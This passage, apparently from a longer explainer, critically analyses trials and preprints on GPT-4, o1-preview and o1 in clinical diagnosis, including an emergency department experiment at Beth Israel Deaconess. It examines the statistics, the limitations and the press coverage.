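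A later trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), used the same diagnostic vignettes and scoring but gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 with a custom prompt. The physician and the AI each analysed the case, then the AI compared the two analyses and criticized both. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored close to 90%.

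The redesign apparently gave physicians much of the benefit they had missed in 2023. But the 75% seems to come from the answers the second group gave before consulting the AI. These physicians had two attempts at each case, so some of their improvement could have come from thinking about it again. The redesign also changed several things at once, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the prompt specifically.

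### Did they ignore it?

In the diagnostic trial, all 22 physicians whose chat logs survived had used GPT-4 at least once. Siden and colleagues found that one or two physicians skipped it on each of four diagnostic cases, while two to five skipped it on each management case. Physicians skipped GPT-4 too rarely to explain the 16-point gap, and they skipped it more often in the management trial, where access helped.

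A physician can also read the chatbot's answer and not believe it. In *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 physicians who had just worked through three cases with GPT-4. The physicians described themselves as filters who used their own knowledge to decide which parts of the output mattered. This filtering would remove many errors, but it could also remove a correct diagnosis that the physician did not recognize. This is probably the most natural explanation for the diagnostic result. It explains the management result less well, because the interviewees generally disliked GPT-4's management answers, which they found too broad, and said they relied more on their own experience for those cases.

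In a separate trial led by Goh, doctors reconsidered their answers after seeing the AI's advice and became significantly more accurate, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

Doctors can also influence the model. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave LLMs 61 published NEJM cases along with a simulated clinician's reasoning. When the clinician's list left out the true diagnosis, the models became less likely to include it, by an average of 5.4 percentage points and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. A doctor who told GPT-4 about a wrong hunch might therefore have received a worse answer than the researchers did with their neutral prompt. That could explain some of the gap, but GPT-4 was not among the models that Lopez and colleagues describe, and physicians who pasted in whole cases should have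 been less exposed to this effect.

### Did they defer to it?

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, suggested the opposite problem in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, that doctors "may unconsciously defer to the AI's answer rather than thinking independently." Xing based this on the management cases, where physicians with GPT-4 had scored 41%, about the same as GPT-4 alone (42%) and well above physicians without it (34%).

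The scores cannot show whether physicians deferred to GPT-4. Physicians who copied GPT-4 would score about the same as GPT-4, but so would physicians who took some of its points, rejected others and added their own. The match is also imprecise, since the interval for the difference runs from 9 points below the model to 7 points above it. Testing for deferral would require comparing each physician's answers before and after seeing GPT-4's, or planting errors in GPT-4's replies to see who repeated them. The management trial did neither, and Siden and colleagues did not check GPT-4's replies for accuracy.

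The other evidence mostly suggests that physicians did not defer to GPT-4 on everything. If they had copied its answers in the diagnostic trial, they should have scored much closer to 92%. In the management trial, copying should have made physicians' scores more alike, but the standard deviation was slightly larger with GPT-4 (17.3 points) than without it (15.5). This is a weak test, because the standard deviation also includes differences between cases. Some physicians may still have deferred on questions where they had no strong view of their own.

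Physicians spent more time on management cases when they used GPT-4. Goh and colleagues suggest that using the chatbot gave them a useful pause to consider the patient's circumstances, and Rodman told Mitchell that it would be valuable to know whether the model adds to physicians' reasoning or merely slows them down. Each extra minute was associated with only 0.6 more points, and the benefit was still 5.4 points after adjustment for time, so the pause is unlikely to be the main reason for the higher scores. Goh and colleagues propose adding a group of physicians whom researchers prompt to stop and reconsider without an LLM.

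### How the trials became historical controls

The trials produced two sets of test cases, rubrics for scoring them, and answers from 142 participants. Brodeur and colleagues reused both sets to test o1-preview, so they had no need to recruit anyone new to compare it with GPT-4 alone and with physicians who did or didn't have GPT-4. The physician scores that Xing quoted from the Science paper, 41.3% and 34.4%, are the medians from the 2025 management trial.

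Reusing the answers saves a lot of work, but it loses the main advantage of a randomized trial. Each trial randomly assigned physicians to work with or without GPT-4, which makes those two groups comparable with each other but not with o1-preview. The physicians had an hour for five or six cases and knew that no patient depended on their answers. These conditions may have lowered their scores and had no real equivalent for the model. The physicians who had GPT-4 were also using an older model, with little or no training in how to use it, so their scores are a poor guide to how well a doctor would do with o1-preview.

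## What did the first o1-preview preprint test and find?

Brodeur and colleagues posted their first preprint on 14 December 2024, three months after OpenAI released o1-preview. It describes five experiments on written cases. Most of the cases and all the physicians' scores came from earlier studies, so the new data were o1-preview's answers and the grades physicians gave them.

| Cases | Answers from o1-preview | Compared with | Source of the comparison |
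|---|---|---|---|
| 143 CPCs | One per case | GPT-4, on 70 of the cases | Kanjee and colleagues |
| 20 Healer cases | 80 (four stages each) | GPT-4, attendings, residents | Cabral's 2024 study |
| 5 Grey Matters cases | One per case | GPT-4, physicians with and without it | Goh and colleagues |
| 6 Landmark cases | One per case | GPT-4, physicians with and without it | Goh and colleagues |
| 5 probability cases | 100 per case | GPT-4, 553 practitioners | Rodman and colleagues; Morgan and colleagues |

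### The published cases

The team first tested o1-preview on all 143 diagnostic CPCs that NEJM published between 2021 and September 2024. The model included the correct diagnosis in its list in 78.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 70.7% to 84.8%) and ranked it first in 52%. Kanjee and Rodman graded the lists separately and gave the same Bond score to 84% of them (kappa 0.66).

o1-preview put the right disease first in 52% of its CPCs, compared with 39% of 70 CPCs for GPT-4, but o1-preview was tested on a larger set that included some newer cases. The preprint also charts o1-preview against diagnostic programs going back to 2012, each tested on a different selection of CPCs. The 70 cases that both o1-preview and GPT-4 answered allow a fairer comparison. o1-preview listed the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 62 of them (88.6%), and GPT-4 in 51 (72.9%).

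Because both models had the same cases, Brodeur and colleagues could use McNemar's test, which is for paired data. The test counts only the cases that one model got right and the other missed, since cases where both succeeded or both failed cannot show which model is better. If the models were equally good, the counted cases should split about evenly between them.

Call the number of cases that only o1-preview got $b$, and the number that only GPT-4 got $c$. The totals of 62 and 51 mean that $b$ must exceed $c$ by 11. The preprint does not give the two numbers, but its p-value of 0.015 fits 14 and 3:

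$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(14 - 3 - 1)^2}{14 + 3} \approx 5.9$$

The 1 in the numerator is a small correction for cases coming in whole numbers. If the models were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 1.5% of the time. On this reading, both models succeeded on 48 cases and both failed on five.

This is reasonable evidence of progress, but it rests on 17 cases. If the graders had marked three of o1-preview's 14 extra successes one step lower, as "closely related" instead of "very close", the p-value would have risen to about 0.06.

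The experiment can show that o1-preview beat GPT-4 on difficult published cases, but it doesn't directly compare the model with doctors, because no physicians took the test.

### One case that GPT-4 missed

The preprint includes three cases that o1-preview solved and GPT-4 did not. *Case 26-2022* (Reddy, Price and colleagues, 2022) describes one of them, a 48-year-old woman with cystic lung disease. Her final diagnosis was Langerhans-cell histiocytosis of the lung and liver, a disease in which immature immune cells build up in the tissues.

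GPT-4 offered nine diagnoses and got a Bond score of 0. Seven of the nine explicitly involved eosinophils, a type of white blood cell that often increases in allergies and parasitic infections. Its list began with a form of blood vessel inflammation, then hypereosinophilic syndrome and eosinophilic pneumonia, and later included lymphoma, metastatic cancer and sarcoidosis, each "with eosinophilic infiltration".

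GPT-4 seems to have based its list on one clue. The clue was reasonable, since eosinophils also appear in the lesions of the disease the woman had, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Langerhans Cell Histiocytosis Treatment (PDQ®)*. But GPT-4 never named that disease.

o1-preview put it first, including the spread beyond the lungs, and got a 5. Its other six suggestions all have some counterpart on GPT-4's list, so the two lists differ mainly by one entry. That entry should have been within reach. The Merck Manuals' *Pulmonary Langerhans Cell Histiocytosis* tells doctors to consider the disease in smokers aged 20 to 40 who have a certain pattern of nodules and cystic changes on a chest X-ray. The patient was somewhat older than that, but cysts were her main finding.

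The model's intermediate reasoning steps may have led it to check other explanations for the eosinophils, but its answer alone isn't enough to tell. The model may also have seen the solution in training, because NEJM published the case more than a year before o1-preview's training data ended. The other two printed examples are older, from 2021. The preprint includes none of the cases that only GPT-4 got right.

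### Choosing the next test

After each differential, the researchers asked o1-preview in the same conversation which diagnostic tests it would order next. Two physicians compared its plan with what the patient's doctors had done. A plan got 2 points if it was nearly identical to the doctors' plan, 1 if it would have helped or would have led to the diagnosis another way, and 0 if it would not have helped. The researchers excluded seven cases in which the question made no sense.

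Of the remaining 136 plans, 119 (87.5%) got the full 2 points, 15 got 1 and two got 0. The preprint gives one example of each:

- **2 points:** A patient had low phosphate and multiple fractures. The doctors measured how much phosphate the kidneys were losing, then the level of a hormone called FGF23, and then used a specialized scan to look for a tumour producing it. o1-preview proposed all three.
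- **1 point:** The doctors of a patient with suspected Crohn's disease ordered a CT scan of the small bowel. o1-preview suggested the MRI version, along with about 30 other tests and referrals to four kinds of specialist.
- **0 points:** A woman with disturbed brain function turned out to have too much ammonia in her blood. o1-preview made 20 suggestions, including a bone marrow biopsy and a test for heavy metals, but not a blood ammonia level.

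A hospital could not sensibly order everything on the second and third lists. Plans are scored on whether they include the useful test, and they lose nothing for listing other tests, so the 87.5% measures how often o1-preview included the useful test. It is weak evidence of how well the model chose between tests. Neither GPT-4 nor any physician answered the same question, so it is hard to judge how impressive the figure is.

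### Notes and dangerous diagnoses

The second experiment reused the 20 Healer cases. Two physicians who had not graded the CPCs, Evelyn Bin Ling of Stanford and Priyank Jain of Cambridge Health Alliance, scored each of o1-preview's 80 notes on the R-IDEA scale. They disagreed on the score for one note.

o1-preview got a perfect 10 on 78 of the 80 notes. GPT-4 had managed 47, attendings 28 and residents 16, and all three differences were far too large to put down to chance. GPT-4's median was already 10, so the improvement shows up only in how often the model reached the maximum.

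To test something closer to patient safety, the researchers used the same cases to measure how many of the cannot-miss diagnoses each list included at the first stage, when a doctor has only the complaint and the vital signs. Two cases had no such diagnoses, which left 18.

In a typical case, o1-preview included 92% of the potentially fatal diagnoses, but the middle half of its results ran from 62% to 100%. Its share was not significantly higher than that of GPT-4, the attendings or the residents, even though its notes were almost perfect by medical educators' standards. With 18 cases and results this spread out, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

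### The Grey Matters cases

o1-preview made its largest gain on management. It answered the five Grey Matters cases once each, with the prompt that Goh and colleagues had used for GPT-4, and Ling and Jain marked the answers with the existing rubrics (kappa 0.71).

| | Median score | Middle half of scores | Estimated lead of o1-preview, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 86% | 82–87% | |
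| GPT-4 alone | 42% | 33–52% | 41.6 (22.9 to 60.4) |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 41% | 31–54% | 42.5 (25.2 to 59.8) |
| Physicians without GPT-4 | 34% | 23–48% | 49.0 (31.7 to 66.3) |

The estimates in the last column come from a mixed-effects model, which compares the groups after adjusting for how hard each case is and for how answers from the same person tend to be similar. The analysis counts each AI model as a single participant.

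Even the low ends of these intervals are large. In the 23-point atrial fibrillation case, a rise from 42% to 86% would mean going from about 10 points to about 20. The rubrics don't deduct points for mistakes, so the higher scores show that o1-preview's answers were much more complete, but not necessarily that the decisions in them were better. Different physicians had also graded the earlier answers.

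Doctors can reach this level. The long answer to the atrial fibrillation case earned 21 points, or 91%, though most participants scored far lower.

### The Landmark cases

o1-preview also did very well on the six unpublished diagnostic cases. Its median was 97%, compared with 92% for GPT-4 alone, 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for physicians without it. If each case is worth 19 points, as the percentages suggest, o1-preview typically lost one point or none. There was almost no room to beat GPT-4 by more, and the estimated difference of 4.4 points is well within chance (−19.0 to 27.7).

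In the mixed-effects model, o1-preview scored 20.2 points higher than physicians without GPT-4. The difference was large but just missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold (95% interval −0.4 to 40.9, p = 0.055).

The reason is the amount of data on o1-preview's side. Dozens of physicians had worked on these cases, but o1-preview counts as one participant who went through six cases once. Physicians' scores vary a good deal from person to person and from case to case, and the statistical model allows for the same kind of variation in o1-preview. From a single pass, it cannot tell a participant who is always excellent from one who had a good day. The width of the interval implies a standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, of

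$$\frac{40.9 - (-0.4)}{2 \times 1.96} \approx 10.5$$

The lead is therefore 20.2/10.5, or about 1.92 standard errors, and significance requires roughly 1.96.

In the original trial, Goh and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the same physicians. This lead was smaller than o1-preview's, but it was statistically significant (p = 0.03) because they had run GPT-4 on the cases three times and the standard error was only about 7 points. Two more runs of o1-preview would probably have been enough to show whether its lead was significant too, and they would have cost very little. But they would not have shown how o1-preview does on other cases, and six cases are a small sample.

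The comparison on the Grey Matters cases was nearly as noisy, with a standard error of about 9 points, but it easily reached significance because the lead was more than twice as large.

Brodeur and colleagues write that o1-preview "performed comparably" to the physicians on the Landmark cases, even though it scored 20 points higher. The data are consistent with a lead of anywhere from zero to 40 points, and a null finding is not evidence that two groups are equivalent. The review *Augmentation or erosion* makes the same point about the 2024 trial, in which access to GPT-4 made no significant difference.

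### Probability estimates

The last experiment used Morgan's five cases. The table covers the four clinical scenarios. The error is the average distance from the reference value, in percentage points, so lower is better.

| Case | Stage | Evidence, % | o1-preview's median, % | Error, o1-preview | Error, GPT-4 | Error, clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Before test | 25–42 | 70 | 31.6 | 39.5 | 47.7 |
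| | After positive | 46–65 | 95 | 37.5 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| | After negative | 10–19 | 28.5 | 14.8 | 10.7 | 39.9 |
| Breast cancer | Before test | 0.2–0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| | After positive | 3–9 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 47.6 |
| | After negative | under 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.3 |
| Cardiac ischemia | Before test | 1–4.4 | 5 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 11.9 |
| | After positive | 2–11 | 10.9 | 5.7 | 56.5 | 56.3 |
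| | After negative | 0.4–2.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 8.6 |
| Urinary tract infection | Before test | 0–1 | 15 | 13.8 | 26.2 | 32.4 |
| | After positive | 0–8.3 | 90 | 78.2 | 87.8 | 62.2 |
| | After negative | 0–0.1 | 1 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 11.8 |

Brodeur and colleagues describe o1-preview and GPT-4 as similar, apart from the heart case. That summary is fair, though perhaps slightly harsh on o1-preview, which had the smaller error in 10 of the 12 rows, mostly by small margins.

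The heart case is the exception. GPT-4 had given a positive stress test far too much weight, raising its estimated probability of disease from 3% to 69%. o1-preview raised its estimate from 5% to 10.9%. In odds, that is an increase from 0.053 to 0.122, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, within the range the evidence supports.

o1-preview did not apply Bayes' rule consistently. A positive chest X-ray should multiply the odds of pneumonia by about 2.6, but o1-preview's medians imply a factor of 8. For a positive urine culture, the evidence supports a factor of 9, while o1-preview's medians imply about 51. The typical ratios that Morgan and colleagues found among clinicians were closer to the evidence in both cases (4.8 and 9.0). o1-preview's strong result on the stress test apparently did not come from a general habit of applying Bayes' rule to patients.

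In the urinary case, o1-preview made much the same mistake as GPT-4. It started from a lower estimate but still gave the man, who had no pain or difficulty urinating, a 90% chance of infection after a positive culture. This is the only row in which the clinicians clearly did better than o1-preview.

### Was this "superhuman"?

The preprint's title claims "superhuman performance" on the reasoning tasks of a physician. The December abstract was more restrained, reporting significant improvements in generating differential diagnoses and in the quality of diagnostic and management reasoning, but none in probabilistic reasoning or triage differential diagnosis (the cannot-miss measure from the Healer cases).

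"Superhuman" in the title compares o1-preview with people, while the improvements in the abstract can also mean gains over GPT-4. On the probability cases, o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4, and both were more accurate than the practitioners in nearly every comparison. On the CPCs, o1-preview clearly improved on GPT-4, but there were no physicians to compare it with.

The claim that o1-preview outperformed people therefore depends mostly on the Healer notes, the Grey Matters cases and the probability estimates, with some support from the Landmark cases. In all of these, o1-preview did better than the typical participant, but "superhuman" suggests more than that. Attendings wrote 28 perfect notes on the Healer cases, and at least one physician scored above 90% on a Grey Matters case. The participants were mostly generalists and doctors in training, working through exercises under time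 limits. None of the experiments compared o1-preview with a specialist in the disease in question.

The result on cannot-miss diagnoses is the hardest to reconcile with the preprint's title. A doctor seeing a patient for the first time most needs to consider conditions that require urgent care, and o1-preview had no significant lead over any comparison group in identifying them, including the residents.

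## How was the model tested on real emergency department patients, and what does the result show?

All five experiments in the first preprint used cases prepared for teaching or testing. For a sixth, Brodeur and colleagues had o1, GPT-4o and two physicians write differential diagnoses from the records of real patients in the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess. *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Rodman had expected a fun experiment that wouldn't work very well. Buckley has since called it the most important of the six, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients in a New Study*.

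### The patients and their records

The team randomly chose 80 patients from a two-week period who had come to the emergency department and then gone on to the general medicine service or the medical intensive care unit. The team could not retrieve one patient's data, so the revised preprint has 79 cases. The Science paper has 76.

For each patient, the team copied text from the electronic record at three points in the visit, which they call touchpoints:

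- At triage, a nurse decides how quickly a doctor should see the patient. The text gave the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, how they had arrived, an urgency number, the nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis.
- At evaluation, the text came from the emergency physician. It included the history, the physical examination, laboratory results, imaging reports and a section on medical decision making.
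- At admission, the text came from the team taking over the patient. It included a new history and examination, followed by an assessment and plan.

Residents had written many of the later notes, and in those cases the team also included what the attending had added.

The team took the text for the middle touchpoint from the end of the emergency visit, when test results were already in the record. The touchpoint's name is therefore a little misleading, and press accounts usually describe it instead as the patient's first contact with a doctor.

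The experiment used unedited notes that busy staff had written for other staff, whereas a CPC is an edited account. Rodman told NPR that his main conclusion was that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department", according to Smithsonian magazine.

Kanjee and Rodman determined each patient's diagnosis by independently reading the entire record, including follow-up visits, and then resolving their disagreements in person. They therefore had later information that neither the models nor the two physicians had. Their diagnoses are still expert readings of a chart, so they are probably less certain than the solution to a CPC, which often depends on a decisive test.

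### Hiding who wrote each list

The two physicians, both board-certified internists, got the same text as the models and wrote a differential diagnosis for every patient at each of the three touchpoints. With 76 patients, each participant produced 228 lists.

A grader could easily have told these lists apart by their style. A doctor might write "PE" where an LLM would write "pulmonary embolism" and add an explanation. The team therefore rewrote all the lists in the same style. A script extracted the diagnosis names, and an LLM running on the team's own hardware spelled out the abbreviations. Each result was a plain ranked list of no more than five diagnoses.

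Adrian Haimovich, an emergency physician on the team, compared 100 of the rewritten lists with the originals. He found one error, a differential that the process had turned into a list of follow-up tests. The team redid that one by hand.

Kanjee and Rodman then gave each list a Bond score without knowing who had written it. They agreed on the exact score 54% of the time (kappa 0.51) and settled the rest by discussion. On the CPCs, the same two graders had agreed 84% of the time. Random grading errors would tend to make a real difference between o1 and the physicians harder to detect rather than create one, but they also make a lead of a few patients less trustworthy.

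As before, a score of 4 or 5 counted as a success, regardless of where the diagnosis appeared on the list. A letter to *Science*, reprinted in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, incorrectly describes o1 as placing the correct diagnosis at the top.

The graders also guessed whether a human or an AI had written each list. In the revised preprint, one answered "can't tell" for 83.5% of the lists and guessed correctly for 14.8%. The other answered "can't tell" for 84.6% and guessed correctly for 2.7%. Brodeur and colleagues call the blinding successful, which seems right for the great majority of lists.

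If those percentages are shares of all the lists, one grader guessed the source of the remaining 16.5% or so and was right nine times out of ten. The other guessed about as often but was right less than one time in five. Half of the lists came from AI, so random guesses should be right about half the time. Both results suggest that some lists still contained clues to their source, and that the two graders interpreted those clues in opposite ways. This could have biased the scores only if the graders also favoured one kind of author, and it affected at most about a sixth of the lists for each grader.

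### The results

The table shows how often each participant's list included the exact diagnosis or a very close one, with the number of patients out of 76 in brackets.

| | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Evaluation | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

o1 had the highest score at all three touchpoints, and everyone did better as the record grew. In the revised preprint, Brodeur and colleagues wrote that GPT-4o had also consistently outperformed the physicians, though o1 did better still. If so, at least part of the advantage did not depend on o1's built-in reasoning.

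o1 led Physician 1 by nine patients at triage, eight at evaluation and two at admission, and led Physician 2 by 13, 15 and nine. Taking both physicians together, its lead was about the same at triage and evaluation and roughly half as large at admission. Accounts of the study often say the lead was widest at triage, where there was the least information, but that is true only of the comparison with Physician 1.

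### Could the lead be due to chance?

With 76 patients, each of these percentages is fairly uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for o1's score at triage runs from about 56% to 77%, and Physician 1's 55.3% is just below it.

Comparing two such intervals is not the best test, though, because everyone worked on the same patients. McNemar's test, which the team used on the CPCs, suits such paired data better. If $b$ is the number of patients whom only o1 got right and $c$ is the number whom only the physician got right, the lead is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold when

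$$\frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c} > 3.84$$

The totals give the difference between $b$ and $c$ but not the two numbers. At triage, for example, o1 led Physician 1 by nine patients. The two numbers could be 12 and 3, which would make the lead significant (64/15 ≈ 4.3), or 20 and 11, which would not (64/31 ≈ 2.1).

One can still calculate how large $c$ could be before each lead stopped being significant. As a rough comparison, the last column below gives the value of $c$ expected if o1 and the physician had succeeded and failed independently of each other. The real value is probably lower, because some patients are hard for both.

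| Comparison | o1's lead, in patients | Largest $c$ for a significant lead | $c$ if results were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Physician 1 | 9 | 3 | 14 |
| Triage, Physician 2 | 13 | 12 | 12.5 |
| Evaluation, Physician 1 | 8 | 2 | 13 |
| Evaluation, Physician 2 | 15 | 18 | 11 |
| Admission, Physician 1 | 2 | none | 11 |
| Admission, Physician 2 | 9 | 3 | 10 |

By this test, o1's lead over Physician 2 is very likely significant at evaluation and probably at triage. Its lead over Physician 1 at triage would be significant only if that physician had correctly diagnosed no more than three of the 25 patients o1 missed, which would require the two to have made many of the same mistakes. At admission, a lead of two patients would not be significant no matter which patients each got right. The letter in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning* also reports that the difference from Physician 1 at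 admission is not statistically significant.

o1 did come out ahead in all six comparisons, which looks more convincing than any one of them. But these are not six independent results. They involve the same 76 patients and the same two doctors, and someone who does unusually well or badly on a patient at triage will often do so again at evaluation.

The letter also argues that o1's advantage is concentrated where information is sparse and shrinks as more becomes available. The figures fit this, as o1's lead over Physician 1 fell from 11.8 percentage points at triage to 2.6 at admission. But the standard error of that drop of about 9 points is itself about 10 points, by a rough calculation that ignores the pairing of patients. Accounting for the pairing would probably reduce the error somewhat, but chance could still explain much of the drop.

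### What o1 did not do

The team used the full o1 for the emergency department diagnoses, through a private account on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and used o1-preview only for the written cases. Several press accounts, including those by Angelo and Smithsonian magazine, wrongly report that o1-preview made the emergency department diagnoses. Because the models differed, the gap between o1-preview's 78% on the CPCs and o1's 67% at triage doesn't show how much harder real patients are to diagnose.

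o1 also did not treat anyone. Harvard Magazine described the experiment as taking place "in a live clinical setting", but o1 only read text that hospital staff had already written, and Smithsonian magazine correctly says that the experiment had no effect on patients' care. The press release opened by claiming that the AI had "outperformed human doctors in emergency room decisions". Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, told the Science Media Centre that this was too optimistic, because the task was to write second-opinion differentials and not to make decisions in real time.

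Panthagani (2026), who is training in emergency medicine, pointed out in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* that the study had not tested any emergency doctors, although many headlines said the AI had beaten them. Panthagani later added that NPR and TechCrunch had changed their headlines, and that NPR had also issued a correction.

### Would emergency doctors have done better?

Emergency physicians might have done better than the internists. Panthagani argues that they get far more practice than internists at forming a differential diagnosis from very little information. As evidence, she notes that the internists did worse than o1 at triage and evaluation, which emergency doctors usually lead, but not at admission, which is internists' regular work.

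Two facts weaken this evidence. Only one of the two internists caught up with o1 at admission, while Physician 2 was still nine patients behind. The admission notes also contained the admitting team's own assessment of the patient, which would help a reader of any specialty.

There is also a case for using internists, because all of these patients went on to general medicine or medical intensive care, so their illnesses were mostly the kind that internists treat. An emergency doctor would have more practice working from a nurse's note, but might know less about how an unusual internal illness turns out. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger, and it is hard to guess.

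Having only two physicians is probably a more serious problem than their specialty. The two internists' scores differed by four patients at triage and by seven at each later touchpoint. At admission, Physician 1's score was closer to o1's than to Physician 2's. With two other internists, o1's lead could easily have been noticeably larger or smaller.

Adding patients would not make up for having only two doctors. Suppose internists' true success rates at triage have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average of two randomly chosen internists would then have a standard error of 10/√2, or about 7 points, however many patients they saw. o1 beat the two doctors' average at triage by about 14 points. The experiment is decent evidence that o1 wrote better lists than these two doctors, at least before admission, but much weaker evidence about doctors in general.

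The four limitations that Brodeur and colleagues list in the revised preprint do not include the number of physicians or their specialty.

### Is the final diagnosis the right target?

Panthagani's biggest frustration with the coverage concerns the purpose of triage. An emergency doctor seeing a new patient mainly wants to know whether the patient has something that could kill them, so the doctor's differential leans towards dangerous conditions, even unlikely ones. Limited to five diagnoses for a patient with chest pain, the doctor would favour including a heart attack over heartburn. If the patient turned out to have heartburn, the list could get a low Bond score even though the doctor had done the right thing.

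Brodeur and colleagues largely concede the point. They write that decisions in the emergency department are often about triage (where the patient should go next and what to do immediately) rather than diagnostic accuracy. They say the experiment is best thought of as "a proof-of-concept". The letter in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning* adds that no clinical decision depends on the triage differential alone, because examinations, tests and the response to treatment soon follow.

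How much this affected the scores depends on the patients. Many people in an ordinary waiting room have something minor, so a list that favors dangerous conditions will often miss the final diagnosis. But everyone in this sample was ill enough for the hospital to admit them. Serious conditions must have been the correct answer more often than usual, so a cautious list would have lowered a doctor's score less here than across the whole department.

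Panthagani suggests measuring how often the AI misses a deadly diagnosis. The team had done something similar with the Healer cases, on which o1-preview had no significant lead in listing cannot-miss diagnoses. It could do the same with these patients, because their final diagnoses are known. At triage, o1 missed the diagnosis in 25 of the 76 patients, Physician 1 in 34 and Physician 2 in 38. o1's lead would matter more than the percentages alone indicate if most of its misses were slow-moving conditions that could wait a day, and a good deal less if they included several heart attacks or cases of sepsis.

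The task also did not account for the follow-up tests a differential might lead to. Angelo reports Brodeur as saying that AI models tend to suggest unnecessary tests, which can do more harm than good. A differential with five reasonable entries would get the same Bond score whether it led to one well-chosen blood test or several scans.

### The notes already contained opinions

By the second touchpoint, other doctors had done much of the diagnostic work. The text given to o1 included the emergency physician's decision making, and at admission it included the next team's assessment and plan. Panthagani objects that headlines about "ER tasks" overlook this. o1 did not interview or examine patients or choose which tests to order, and it read written imaging reports rather than the scans themselves.

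The comparison with the internists is still fair in this respect, because they read the same notes. But when o1 listed the right diagnosis for 62 patients at admission, some of those diagnoses were presumably already in the notes, so 81.6% doesn't measure how well o1 could diagnose patients by itself. This may also help explain why Physician 1 nearly caught up, since two careful readers will often both find a diagnosis that is already written down.

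The triage text reflected the least clinician judgment of the three touchpoints, but it still included a presumptive diagnosis and whatever the nurse had thought worth recording. A nurse who writes "worse when lying flat" has already picked out a useful clue.

The notes also recorded the emergency doctors' own diagnoses. The team could have scored these alongside the lists from o1 and the internists, which would have answered another of Panthagani's objections by bringing dozens of real emergency assessments into the study. The comparison would have been imperfect, because doctors write notes to guide care and keep a record, and they may not mention every possibility they have considered. But it would have shown how often o1 listed the right diagnosis when the treating doctor had not.

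### One hospital, and no breakdown of the errors

The sample came from two weeks at one large academic hospital in Boston. It left out patients the emergency department sent home and those who went to surgery or another specialty. The experiment therefore could not test whether o1 can tell which patients need a hospital bed, which is a large part of emergency work.

Aldo Faisal, a professor of AI and neuroscience at Imperial College London, called the evaluation methods exemplary but doubted that results from Boston would tell us much about "a 78-year-old in a London emergency department with a head injury". Faisal leads a project to build a European medical model, as the Science Media Centre notes, so he has a stake in the argument. His concern is still reasonable, because hospitals differ in both their patients and their notes. At a teaching hospital, residents write long notes on a patient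 and attendings add to them. A department with shorter notes would give the model less information, and this experiment didn't measure how much the model's score would fall as a result.

The researchers also say the AI might do worse with more data, such as the record of someone who has been in hospital for days, according to Smithsonian magazine.

In another objection, Wei Xing, the Sheffield researcher who raised the possibility of deference to AI, told the Science Media Centre that the gap at triage was genuine but that the study did not analyze "where or for whom the model fails". The errors might be concentrated among elderly patients, people who don't speak English or people with unusual symptoms, and an average would hide this. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that performance could vary with the diagnosis, the patient's characteristics and the place of practice in ways their study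 did not detect.

Xing is right that this matters, but 76 patients are too few to settle it. If 15 of them did not speak English and o1 listed the right diagnosis for ten, the estimate for that group would be 67%, with a margin of error of about 24 points. Even if o1 were much less accurate for such patients, the experiment would probably not show it. A list of the 25 diagnoses that o1 missed at triage would be informative even with this sample.

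### A second set of eyes

Rodman interprets the result fairly modestly. In June 2026 he told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the models' strong diagnostic scores hold up on real patients' records, not just on vignettes. He added that deploying a model would not by itself improve patients' care. The experiment supports this reading reasonably well, since o1 worked from unedited notes on randomly chosen patients and did at least about as well as two qualified internists who had the same text.

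He sees the most obvious use in catching mistakes early. A system could run in the background over patients' records and alert someone when a doctor seems to be making a mistake. Prospective trials would have to show whether this helps patients, but the 76 existing cases could provide a first estimate of how such a system would perform. That would require counting the patients whose doctors had the wrong diagnosis while o1 listed the right one, and those whose doctors were right but for whom o1 would have raised a false alarm. Neither count can be worked out from the scores of o1 and the two internists.

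## What changed between the preprint and the Science paper?

The first preprint, which the team posted on 14 December 2024, included only written cases. The team added the emergency department experiment in a revision on 19 May 2025. It posted another version on 2 June 2025, the day it submitted the manuscript to Science. The journal accepted the paper on 23 February 2026 and published it on 30 April 2026.

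The results on real patients were nearly a year old when they made the news. They had been publicly available since May 2025 but first appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in April 2026. In its coverage, Smithsonian magazine wrote that AI had so far done well only on curated case studies and that researchers had "now" tested it on real hospital records.

The May version already had the emergency cases, so the June version did not introduce them either. Given its date, the June version is probably close to the manuscript the journal's reviewers first read.

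| | Preprint | Science paper |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Superhuman performance of a large language model…* | *Performance of a large language model…* |
| Authors | 18 in December 2024 | 25 |
| Experiments | Five in December 2024, six in 2025 | Six |
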